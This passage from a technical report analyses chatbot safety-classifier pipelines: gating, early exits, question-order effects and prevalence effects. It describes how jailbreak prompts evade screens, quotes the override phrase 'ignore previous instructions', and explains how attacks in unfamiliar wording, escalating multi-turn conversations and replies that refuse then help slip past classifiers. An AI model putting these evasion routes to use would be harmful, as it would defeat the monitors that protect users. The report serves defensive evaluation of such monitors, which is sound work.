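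4. Start over with Y first.

Because the audit makes both copies, it covers even a first answer that the model would almost never give. The chance of each pair of answers is the chance of the first answer times the chance of the second in the copy that contains that first answer. For most pairs of questions, the answer options had the neutral labels A and B, and the audit repeated everything with the labels swapped.

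The *QQ equality* (short for "quantum question") compares how often the two answers differ in each order:

$$q = P(\text{answers differ} \mid \text{X first}) - P(\text{answers differ} \mid \text{Y first}).$$

The equality holds if $q = 0$, and $q$ was nearly 0 in the Clinton–Gore poll. It also holds closely across 72 human datasets, mostly national surveys. Researchers originally derived it from a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. Kang proves that the simple carryover model described earlier, in which a respondent sometimes repeats the first answer, also satisfies it. Satisfying the equality therefore doesn't show why order affects the answers.

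A pair of questions can satisfy the equality even when their order affects the answers. For one pair in the audit, the model had a 39% chance of answering yes to both questions in one order and a 61% chance of answering no to both. In the other order, it always answered no to both. The two answers always matched in both orders, so the equality held, even though the order changed the chance of a yes by 39 percentage points. The equality held for five of the 18 pairs.

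These results are hard to interpret because the model was nearly certain of its answers for 17 of the 18 pairs. A poll combines many people's answers, so a modest order effect changes the result by a few points. A model that is almost certain behaves more like a single respondent, whose answer either flips completely or seems not to move. The order effects for individual questions therefore ranged from almost zero to 99 points.

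An earlier answer can also have a strong effect that is hard to see because the model is nearly certain. If it lowers the probability of a yes from 99.99% to 99%, the change looks trivial, but it is a drop of 4.6 in log-odds, enough to take an undecided model from 50% to 1%. A pair of questions with no visible order effect may therefore still have a large coupling, which would change the answer in a more doubtful case.

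Swapping the labels A and B also changed the verdict on the equality for four of the 13 pairs that used them. For one pair, the swap changed $q$ from −0.56 to +0.92. When the model was asked to answer as a survey respondent, its answers were still nearly certain in seven of the eight pairs tested.

Kang tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and makes no claim about others. Armstrong found that this model used its earlier answers in an unusual way. The audit is more useful as a method than as an estimate of how large order effects are in current models.

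### How to test order on rare harm

An experiment on rare harm would use the same harm question and the same conversations, and vary only what comes before the question. The comparisons in this table would separate the main explanations for a change in the model's answers.

| Before the question about harm | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| Nothing, in a second run | Random variation |
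| Irrelevant text as long as the other questions | The effect of a longer prompt |
| "Is this an ordinary task?", answered yes | Carryover from a benign label |
| "Is this an ordinary task?", answered no | Carryover from the opposite answer |
| Several other questions, in shuffled orders | The effects of asking together and of position |

Every conversation should go through every condition, with no early exits, so the stopping rule can't affect the results. The harmful examples should include some with faint signs of harm and some that are also ordinary tasks. If they were all blatant requests, order would appear to have little effect, because carryover rarely changes answers the model gives with high confidence.

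The researchers should report recall and the false positive rate separately, along with how many harmful conversations each condition newly catches and newly misses. They should also collect graded scores to find out whether an earlier "yes, this is an ordinary task" only raises the model's threshold for flagging a conversation, which a team could lower again, or makes harmful and benign conversations harder to tell apart.

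The number of harmful conversations in an experiment matters more than the total. Suppose a new order changes the verdict on 10% of harmful conversations, with 7.5% newly missed and 2.5% newly caught, so recall falls by five percentage points. By a standard power calculation, an experiment would need about 310 harmful conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. If 0.01% of traffic is harmful, a random sample would need about 3.1 million conversations to include that many, so researchers would have to gather harmful examples deliberately. They would also need a large benign sample to measure false alarms, because even 10,000 benign conversations would produce only about ten at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

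The results would apply mainly to the models and system prompts in the experiment. A team that changes either would need to rerun at least the baseline and the two carryover conditions, since Armstrong found that a new system prompt alone can change the direction of the effect.

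## Which harmful cases does an early exit lose?

The harmful conversations that early exits lose are often ones the first stage was not designed or trained to detect. The first stage may not check for the relevant sign of harm, or the user may phrase an attack in an unfamiliar way. A single recall figure can hide these losses because it averages them with cases that are easy to catch.

### Signs that the gate does not cover

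Phang and colleagues call their gated set of 25 classifiers EmoClassifiersV1. They illustrate it with a short chat in which a user tells ChatGPT that it is their best friend and ChatGPT replies "Neat!" That chat would go through the pipeline as follows:

1. A language check finds that the chat is in English, so it stays in the study.
2. The five broad classifiers check it for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence.
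3. If at least one broad classifier linked to the narrow question about affectionate language says yes, the pipeline asks that question.
4. If none of them does, the pipeline records that the user expressed no affection.

As with pet names, the recorded "no" could be wrong even if every broad classifier was right, because people who call a chatbot their best friend are not necessarily lonely or dependent. The sample prompt lets the model answer "unsure", which could likewise lead to a wrong "no" because the gate opens only for a "yes".

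The gates seem to have cut the number of classifications by about half. Phang and colleagues ran roughly 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation instead of 25. There is little evidence on how many cues were missed as a result. They checked each classifier against "a small set of internal conversation examples", but their description of the classifiers gives no error rates. They also found that the results correlated with users' answers to a survey. The correlation supports treating the classifiers as a way to describe broad patterns, as Phang and colleagues say they do, but it does not show how many cues were missed because of the gates.

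Gates can also distort comparisons. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. Suppose ChatGPT used pet names equally often in both, but the gate passed 30% of the voice conversations with a pet name and only 10% of the text ones. Pet names would then appear three times as common in voice conversations. The five broad classifiers can't be affected by this distortion because they have no gate in front of them.

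Psychiatric interviews also use gates. An interviewer typically starts the questions on depression by asking about low mood and loss of interest, and skips the rest if the person reports neither. Unlike the gate on affectionate language, this one follows from a definition, since a diagnosis of major depression requires at least one of those two symptoms. A truthful "no" to both rules out the diagnosis, although the interviewer then learns nothing about the person's sleep or thoughts of death. If a depressed person denies both symptoms out of shame, the interviewer misses the diagnosis too.

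A gate can miss an entire type of harmful input that a later classifier is built to catch. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B scored zero on all three of their test sets. They explain that the model looks for 14 kinds of harmful content, and that a typical jailbreak ("ignore previous instructions") contains none of them. If Llama Guard were the gate, almost no jailbreaks would reach the detector behind it, even if that detector were perfect.

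### What one screen dropped

Sharma and colleagues measured some of the losses from their first stage. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened 1,499,397 conversations and dropped those with little relevance to the study, such as purely technical ones. It passed 110,233 (7.35%) to the larger Claude Opus 4.5, which rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. One scale, "reality distortion potential", covers cases such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusion. Opus gave a severe rating on this scale to about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of all those screened.

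To test the screen, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The screen dropped 12% of the conversations in which Opus found any moderate or severe sign, so it kept 88%. If it keeps a share $k$ of the severe reality distortion cases, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate}}{k}.$$

The table applies this to the measured 0.076%, assuming that Opus's ratings are correct.

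| Severe cases the screen keeps | True rate | Missed in the study | Total per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.076% | 0 | 76,000 |
| 90% | 0.084% | about 130 | 84,000 |
| 50% | 0.152% | about 1,140 | 152,000 |

The pooled figure of 88% can't show which row is right, because severe reality distortion is a small part of the pool. Opus found moderate or severe "action distortion potential", where users hand over important decisions to the chatbot, in at least 13,172 conversations. The 1,140 severe reality distortion cases are therefore at most about 9% of conversations with a moderate or severe sign. At 9%, a screen would keep 88% overall whether it kept half of the severe reality distortion cases and 92% of the rest, or 90% of those cases and 88% of the rest.

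Sharma and colleagues also break down the losses by type and severity. They report that the screen kept most moderate and severe cases of every type and dropped mild ones more often, so 50% is probably too pessimistic. But 5,000 ordinary conversations would contain only about four cases of severe reality distortion. Even if such cases were three times as common among the rated conversations, there would be only about 11. If the screen kept 10 of those 11, that would be consistent with a true retention rate anywhere from about 62% to 98%.

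The rated conversations also differ from ordinary ones. The screen passed 21.6% of them, about three times the share it passed in the main study. If people tend to rate conversations where something went obviously well or badly, the screen may do worse on ordinary traffic.

The screen was more likely to drop conversations with only one of two kinds of warning sign than those with both. It dropped 11.7% of conversations with a moderate or severe distortion potential, 9.0% of those with a moderate or severe "amplifying factor", such as a vulnerable user, and 12.1% of those with either or both. The combined rate can be higher than the other two only if the screen dropped more than 12.1% of the conversations with just one kind of sign and less than 9.0% of those with both.

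The screen deliberately removes conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues think a chatbot should not empower people to do harm. That makes sense for a study of disempowerment. But if a user believes a neighbor is spying on them and asks for help hurting the neighbor, the conversation may never be rated for reality distortion.

The screen may also have exaggerated the difference between topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe distortion potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The real gap is probably large, but a screen that drops purely technical conversations is more likely to miss a person in trouble who is asking about code.

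### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Majhi and colleagues built a three-stage pipeline called GuardChain. The first two stages run on ordinary processors. The first looks for fixed text patterns, and the second, LightGBM, scores each prompt from 0 to 1 using the frequencies of words and short strings of characters. The third, Mamba-130M, is a small neural network that runs on a graphics processor. Like the Gemini probe, LightGBM decides the cases at both ends of its scale. It sends Mamba any prompt whose score is no more than $\delta$ from 0.5. By default, $\delta$ is 0.15, so a prompt that scores below 0.35 exits as harmless.

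The hardest test for LightGBM used 3,196 attacks from five collections that were absent from its training data, along with 100 harmless prompts.

| Stages in use | Attacks caught | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 1 | 3,195 |
| Text patterns and LightGBM | 889 | 2,307 |
| All three | 1,286 | 1,910 |

The full pipeline caught only 40% of the attacks and missed 1,910. Mamba alone missed about 80, or 2.5%, so it would have caught at least 1,830 of the attacks that the pipeline missed. The early exit therefore caused almost all the losses. Majhi and colleagues say that LightGBM confidently passed 72% of the attacks as harmless, but that figure includes 397 that Mamba then caught, so the pipeline lost 60%.

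LightGBM fails this way because it gives almost no weight to words that weren't in its training data. An attack written in unfamiliar words therefore gets a low score instead of an uncertain one, and exits as harmless.

Mamba's high recall may overstate how well it recognizes attacks. It wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with seven for the full pipeline, so part of its recall comes from flagging more readily. It may also have seen similar attacks in training. Majhi and colleagues used the same trained version of Mamba in all their tests, and they describe its training data only as jailbreaks and disguised prompts. Such exposure can raise scores considerably. The F1 score of another model, Gemma 2 2B, rose from 0.795 to 0.997 on these attacks when its training data included the same collections. Even so, the early exit kept attacks that Mamba could recognize from reaching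 it.

Widening the margin sends more prompts to Mamba. The table shows the pipeline's F1 score at two margins. "Disguised" prompts have altered spelling or invisible characters.

| Test prompts | $\delta = 0.05$ | $\delta = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| Disguised | 0.943 | 0.941 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.478 | 0.573 |

On the unfamiliar attacks, the wider margin raised recall from about 31% to 40% and added less than four milliseconds to the average response time. It made almost no difference on the other two sets. A team that tested only on familiar attacks would therefore see no reason to widen the margin, and might narrow it to save money.

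Majhi and colleagues also tried margins up to 0.35 on disguised prompts. With LightGBM as the first classifier, the F1 score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 as the share of prompts sent to Mamba grew from 4% to 34%. With a simpler classifier, it rose from 0.49 to 0.82 as the share grew from 6% to 55%. These scores are far below those in the table for disguised prompts, even at the same margins, and the paper does not explain the difference. As with unfamiliar attacks, a wider margin recovers some of the misses when the first classifier is confidently wrong, but it loses much of the saving from exiting early.

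An early exit can also happen before the harm appears. In another test, Majhi and colleagues wrote 500 five-message conversations that start with an academic question and end with an open attack. The simpler classifier flagged 96% of the 500, but it flagged 71% of the 500 only at the last message. If it had stopped after four messages, it would have missed three-quarters of the conversations. LightGBM flagged every conversation, usually by the second message, but the conversations followed fixed templates, which probably made them easier to detect.

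### Replies that refuse and then help

A pipeline can lose a harmful case even after every classifier has processed it. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that can perform several safety checks in a single pass. It can label a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, identify which of 14 kinds of harm it contains, and detect whether it refuses the user's request. Fixed rules then combine the results. Under one rule, if the model detects a refusal, the reply's final label is "safe", even if the safety check labelled it "unsafe".

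The rule works for ordinary refusals. A reply such as "I can't explain how to make a nerve agent" contains alarming words, and Zaratiana and colleagues found that such words can trigger false alarms in harmless prompts. But some replies refuse and then help anyway. A chatbot might say that it can't assist with a break-in, then describe how a character in a novel would do it, in enough detail for a reader to copy. The refusal question allows only two answers, "refusal" and "compliance", and neither fully describes such a reply. If the model outputs "refusal", the pipeline labels the instructions "safe".

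Suppose there are 100 such replies, the safety question identifies 90 as unsafe, and the refusal question labels 60 as refusals. At most 40 replies can keep an "unsafe" label. If the ten that the safety question missed are all among those 40, only 30 keep it.

Zaratiana and colleagues write that their override rules add to recall "without reducing it". That is true of the rule for kinds of harm, which can only change "safe" to "unsafe". The refusal rule can only make the opposite change, so it may lower recall and can never raise it. In their test on prompts, the harm rule raised the average F1 score from 87.0 to 87.7. The score rose by 4.3 points on a set of plainly harmful prompts and fell by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation set, where the rule caused more false alarms. They did not test the refusal rule this way, so the number of mixed replies it hides is unknown.

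One fix would be to let a refusal cancel an "unsafe" verdict only when the model finds no specific kind of harm. Another would be to check separately whether the reply contains any of the help the user wanted, as the judges did in the study of system prompts.

### Stopping after one label

When a model is asked to list every label that applies, no rule requires it to stop after the first, but it still has to decide when its list is complete. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) studied how two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 do this, mainly on short texts that could express several emotions or moral concerns.

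The models mostly behaved as if they were choosing a single label several times in a row. At each step, the larger model and the versions with extra training gave one label a probability near 100% and the others almost none, including labels they wrote next. On a set of tweets, when a model added another label, that label had not been the second most probable at the previous step in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The probabilities also looked much the same whether the model was about to stop or continue.

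If a model labels a conversation "ordinary task" with 99% probability and stops, a safety team can't conclude that the chance of a suicide risk is below 1%. The 99% may only be the probability that the model writes that label first, and a suicide-risk label could still apply.

Ma and colleagues put ten worked examples in each prompt and found that the share of the models' answers with several labels roughly followed the share of examples with several labels. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 40 are both ordinary tasks and harmful. Ten prompt examples drawn at random from these conversations would almost certainly include none of the 40, and could teach the model to stop after "ordinary task". A team should therefore include such cases on purpose.

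Querying the model separately for each label avoids the stopping problem, but it did not always improve results. For the larger Llama model, it raised the average F1 score from 0.39 to 0.43 on emotions but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 on moral concerns. BERT, a much older and smaller model that Ma and colleagues trained for each task, scored 0.64 on emotions and 0.82 on moral concerns. None of the labels concerned safety, and models newer than Llama 3 may be better at completing a list. A team can easily check its own model by giving it conversations known to deserve two labels and counting how often it writes both.

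### When stages miss the same cases

The earlier pair of stages, with recalls of 90% and 80%, could together catch from 70% to 80% of harmful conversations, depending on how much their misses overlap. Similar limits hold for any pipeline that flags a conversation only if both stages flag it. If the first stage catches a share $r_1$ of all harmful conversations and the second would catch a share $r_2$ of them, the pipeline's recall $R$ can't exceed the smaller of $r_1$ and $r_2$.

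There is also a lower limit. The first stage misses a share $1 - r_1$ and the second a share $1 - r_2$. The pipeline loses the most when these two groups have no conversation in common, and even then it loses no more than their sum. It therefore keeps at least $1 - (1 - r_1) - (1 - r_2) = r_1 + r_2 - 1$. Recall can't be negative, so

$$\max(0,\; r_1 + r_2 - 1) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min(r_1, r_2).$$

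With $K$ stages, the same argument gives a lower limit of $r_1 + \dots + r_K - (K - 1)$, or zero if that is negative.

| Recall of each stage | Lowest possible | If misses are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| 60% and 50% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Five stages at 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |

The range is narrow for two good stages and wide when the stages are weak or there are many of them. A team that has tested each stage separately can therefore predict fairly well how two good stages will perform together, but it needs to test a longer pipeline as a whole.

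Misses often overlap because some conversations are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of the harmful conversations are blatant and both stages catch all of them. The other half are subtle, and the stages independently catch 80% and 60% of them. The stages then have recalls of 90% and 80% over all harmful conversations, as in the first row. The pipeline's recall is 74%, close to the 72% it would be if the stages' misses were independent over all harmful conversations. But the pipeline catches only 48% of the subtle conversations, which account for all of its misses.

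Overlap instead lowers recall when a single "yes" is enough to flag a conversation. The combined recall is then $r_1 + r_2 - R$, where $R$ is the share that both stages catch. For stages with recalls of 90% and 80%, it is 98% if their misses are independent, but only 90% if the second stage catches nothing that the first one missed. So when two stages miss the same cases, adding the second loses little recall if both must flag a conversation, and gains little if either one can.

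Even different kinds of classifiers can share more errors than chance would produce. Majhi and colleagues found that Mamba and a classifier based on word counts had only 23% of their errors on familiar prompts in common, and conclude that the two fail on different inputs. Each made somewhat more than 200 errors on 5,924 prompts, so they would share about ten if their errors were independent. A 23% overlap means they shared at least 50, whether the percentage is of one classifier's errors or of all the errors combined. The second classifier is still useful, but less than it would be if the errors were independent.

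Training data can create such overlaps. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on examples that people had already labelled safe or unsafe. They used GPT-4.1 to label the kind of harm in the unsafe examples, but labelled the safe ones "benign" without checking them, which is an early exit in the training data. If someone had wrongly labelled a harmful example safe, GLiGuard learned that mistake for both safety and kind of harm, so its answer on the second is less likely to correct its answer on the first.

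## Do judges miss more when harm is rare?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, mainly because they demand more evidence before they report one. There is much less evidence about language models. A model that judges each conversation in a fresh prompt has no record of earlier conversations, so rarity can affect it only through its training, its instructions or other items in the same prompt.

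### Rare weapons and rare road hazards

In 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. Misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, according to *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an earlier search experiment by Wolfe's group, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *prevalence effect*.

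Two changes in behavior contribute to the higher miss rate. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) concluded that when targets are rare, people raise the threshold for calling an item a target and give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. Giving up sooner is the human equivalent of an early exit in a pipeline. Someone who stops before looking at the part of the image that contains the target will miss it, however low their threshold is.

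A stricter threshold can increase misses when harm is rare, even if people seldom stop looking early. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) asked drivers whether dashboard videos contained a hazard. Each video lasted a third of a second, which left little time to give up early. They ran the experiment three times, each with a different kind of feedback and 16 new participants.

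| Feedback | Misses when 50% of clips had a hazard | Misses when 4% did |
|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% |

When participants received feedback after every answer, their false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% as hazards became rare, and their sensitivity ($d'$) did not change significantly. They could still tell hazards from ordinary traffic, but they needed more evidence to report one. Without feedback, the difference in misses between rare and common hazards was small enough to be due to chance.

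The stricter threshold made sense as a way to reduce total errors. With a $d'$ of about 2.5 and hazards in 4% of clips, the threshold that produces the fewest errors would miss about half of the hazards, and the participants missed 40%. Their feedback was "correct" or "incorrect", which gave misses and false alarms equal weight, although they are not equally bad on a real road.

In another experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues found that participants missed 57% of hazards at a prevalence of 1% and 37% at 10%. They had warned half the participants about this effect, telling them that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". The warning made no significant difference, but each person saw only five hazards at the lower prevalence, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

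### Why feedback matters

Rarity can even make people less strict. Lyu and colleagues showed people dots whose colors ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers cut the share from the blue half of the range from 50% to 10%. People then became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue if they got no feedback, and less willing if they did. Either way, $d'$ stayed about the same.

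Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. Someone without feedback may notice a long run of "not blue" answers and compensate by saying "blue" more often. Someone with feedback sees that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become stricter about saying "blue".

The reversal is less reliable in search tasks, where withholding feedback more often only weakens or removes the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's thresholds were stricter at low prevalence by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every answer. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because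 shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

People who review chatbot conversations seldom learn whether a "harmless" verdict was right. Caruso and colleagues warn that the laboratory figures may exaggerate how much more people miss when targets are rare in other jobs with little immediate feedback, and the same may be true for these reviewers.

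### An experiment with blood cells

Feedback can also help reduce misses. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms.

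Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They used DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were "blasts", which are cancerous. Two-thirds of the images stood in for new, unlabeled images, and blasts always made up 20% of these. The other third had known answers. Participants received feedback only on images in this third, and only these counted toward prizes.

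The experiment varied two things:

- the share of blasts among the images with feedback, which was either 20% or 50%
- the form of the answer, which was either yes or no, or a probability from a slider

With 20% blasts in the feedback images, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy cells. Balanced feedback, with 50% blasts, reduced misses and increased false alarms regardless of the form of the answers. The feedback may not be the only cause. Feedback images made up a third of the stream, so raising their share of blasts from 20% to 50% also raised the share in the full stream from 20% to 30%. It also changed the incentives, since a strict threshold loses more points when half of the scored images are blasts. The distinction may not matter to a platform that only wants fewer misses.

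Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers did little for individual accuracy, but it helped when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, combining nine yes-or-no votes missed 28% of blasts, while averaging nine probabilities missed far fewer. This fits the argument for graded scores, since an average preserves the difference between a confident "no" and a close call.

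More votes do not always help. In an earlier experiment with students, which the paper reanalyzes, individuals missed 51% of blasts at a prevalence of 10%, and a majority vote of seven missed more. If each voter independently catches a blast with probability $p$, a majority of three catches it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.4$, this is only 35%. Language models that vote on whether a conversation is harmful would have the same problem if all their thresholds were too strict.

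Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities afterwards. Their formula turns a probability $q$ into a new one, $f(q)$, with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that they estimated from the images with known answers:

$$\ln\frac{f(q)}{1-f(q)} = \alpha \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \beta.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, for example, 36% becomes 70%, while 10% becomes 8%. A correction like this can flag cases that fell just short of the threshold without flagging much else.

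Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60% when feedback was unbalanced. One likely reason is that a person with weak evidence should give a probability not far above 20%, and so rarely reaches 50%. Averaging nine such answers keeps the result low, even though nine people who each lean slightly towards "blast" are stronger evidence together than any one of them. When Epping and colleagues applied the correction again to the group averages, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

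These corrections need plenty of known positives, which a safety team would have to collect deliberately.

### What a model learns in training

The rarity of a category can affect a model through the human labels it is trained on. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the different sets of labels and found that the classifiers largely reproduced the pattern of errors in those labels. Those trained on the yes-or-no votes that missed 28% of blasts missed 24% themselves. If people label safety data while harm is rare, and feedback makes them stricter about what they call harmful, a classifier trained on their labels can become stricter too, even though it never sees a stream of conversations.

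The balance of the training data can also affect how often a judge misses harm. Doubling the share of safe examples made Qwen3Guard call some borderline cases safe, its developers reported.

Language models also learn which text is common, and *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2024) showed how this can affect their answers. With the same decoding rule, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 is now very old, and decoding a sentence is a different task from choosing a label. The result makes it plausible that a model would favor a familiar label in a doubtful case, but it doesn't show that the favored label would be "harmless".

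For some models, false alarms are clearly a bigger problem than misses, even when harm is fairly rare. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small models one sentence at a time. On a collection of online comments of which 11% were toxic, Llama 3 8B flagged 37%. It caught 98% of the toxic comments, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic.

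What a model has learned about a label can be hard to change with a prompt. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to label toxic messages from sources such as Twitter, online games and news sites. They first gave only the name of the task, then added definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts. The extra information corrected 34.8% of the original errors. It corrected about half of the errors made with a stated confidence of 60–70%, but only 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%.

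The extra text also caused new errors. Adding the right definition changed 11.3% of labels and raised accuracy by about two percentage points. On a yes-or-no task, every changed label is either a correction or a new mistake, so the definition corrected 6–7% of labels and introduced errors in 4–5%.

Casanova and colleagues did not vary how common toxicity was, and the errors they report include false alarms as well as misses. Their results support the idea that training gives models a fairly fixed concept of toxicity, but they are not evidence that the concept narrows when toxicity is rare.

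### What the instructions say

Instructions can still move a model's threshold. Casanova and colleagues deliberately gave the models definitions from the wrong collections. With narrow definitions, which counted only attacks on people's race, religion or similar traits, the share of messages the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With broad definitions, which counted any disruptive behavior, it was 9 to 13 points too high. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it did not indicate that the definition was wrong.

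None of these prompts included information about how common toxic messages were. In people, knowing the prevalence can be enough to produce the prevalence effect, even without continuing feedback. The students who missed 51% of blasts knew the prevalence in advance and received feedback only in practice rounds. Including "harmful conversations are extremely rare" in a model's prompt might have a similar effect, but this is an argument by analogy.

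A safety team could easily test the effect of telling the model that harm is rare by running the same labelled conversations with and without that sentence in the prompt. If the sentence lowered both recall and the false positive rate, it would have made the model require more evidence before flagging a conversation, which is the right response to rarity if both kinds of error are equally bad. A prompt that mentions the rarity of harm should therefore also explain how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

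### Harmful sentences in a long prompt

For a model, the closest equivalent to a security screener's stream of bags is the other items in the prompt. Ghorbanpour and Fraser built prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens from unrelated numbered sentences and asked models to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They made 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each prompt harmful and repeated each setting 128 times.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on toxic comments, offensive language and hate speech. For each type of content, all three models found a larger share of the harmful sentences when there were more of them, and a smaller share when the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed.

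At low harm ratios, Llama 3 had lower recall on the long prompts than on single sentences, but it also raised fewer false alarms. For hate speech and offensive language at harm ratios of 5% and 10%, its macro-F1, which gives the harmful and harmless classes equal weight, was slightly higher on the long prompts than when it judged the same sentences one by one. A safety team worried about misses might still prefer single sentences because recall was higher.

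The models flagged roughly as many sentences as were harmful, but they often flagged harmless ones. Matching the number of flags to the number of harmful sentences could alone explain much of the fall in recall. Suppose a judge has a $d'$ of 2 and always flags exactly as many sentences as are harmful. When 50% of sentences are harmful, it catches 84% of them. When 5% are harmful, it must use a much stricter threshold to limit its flags, and it catches only about 52%, even though it distinguishes harmful from harmless sentences equally well.

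That would closely resemble the stricter threshold in people. But Ghorbanpour and Fraser did not calculate $d'$, so the models may instead have become worse at telling the sentences apart. The drop in recall when the researchers added harmless sentences is especially hard to interpret because those prompts were also longer.

In another of their tests, Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the prompt and least reliably in the last. Ending its list too soon could explain this pattern, but so could trouble using the later sentences for some other reason. The prompt also told the models to output nothing if unsure, which makes misses more likely at every ratio.

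These results are another reason to avoid judging many conversations in one prompt, at least without testing recall first. They are also relevant to a single long conversation in which one message is alarming, although real conversations are more coherent than random sentences. The models tested were small and old, and the lowest ratio was 5%, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

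### Rare failures and how to ask about them

In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) used a setup closer to a continuous stream, in which three small models repeatedly used a software tool that failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. Mao measured how many words the models used to explain a failure and how confident they said they were. The experiment was not designed to measure detection, so it can't show whether rarity raises the miss rate.

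When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations averaged 28 words at a failure rate of 5% and 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. When they explained failures at the end of a batch, the average was between 32 and 43 words at every rate. Mao concludes that whether rarity appears to matter depends on how the models are asked.

The statistics do not fully support that conclusion. With immediate explanations, the rise and fall in length was not distinguishable from a flat line, and the regression explained less than 1% of the variation. A separate test found no significant difference in how immediate and batched explanations changed with rarity. There is better evidence that batching made the stated confidence of two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, much steadier.

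In a smaller part of the study that is more relevant to safety classifiers, Mao checked whether the models treated a tool failure as unusual. When the prompt told them that the tool had just failed and asked for an explanation, all three models treated the failure as unusual every time. When they had to notice the failure themselves, Qwen3 described the invalid result correctly but concluded in two of three cases that nothing unusual had happened. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and all of them involved very rare failures, so they can't isolate the effect of rarity. They do suggest checking whether a safety judge describes signs of harm in a conversation but still answers "no".

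### Where rarity is most likely to cause misses

Of the human findings, the shift in threshold has the most support in models. Training data and definitions can both make a model flag less, and sparse harm in a long prompt lowers recall, possibly for the same reason. The idea that a model grows stricter over a long run of harmless conversations is still an analogy. This kind of drift can't happen if every conversation has its own prompt and the model stays the same. It could happen in a long-running chat, where earlier verdicts remain in the context, but most of the human evidence comes from people who learned after each answer whether they were right, and a model judge seldom gets that feedback.

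The analogy to human screeners is looser for quitting early. A language model processes the whole conversation before it answers, so it can't skip the end as a tired screener might. It can stop reasoning too soon, but none of these experiments tested whether rare harm makes it do so.

People work at several points in a safety pipeline, and the prevalence they face varies enormously. In the earlier example of a million conversations, it looks like this:

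| What a reviewer reads | Harmful | All | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Conversations past the gate | 90 | 100,080 | 0.09% |
| Flagged conversations | 72 | 172 | 42% |
| Conversations not flagged | 28 | 999,828 | 0.003% |

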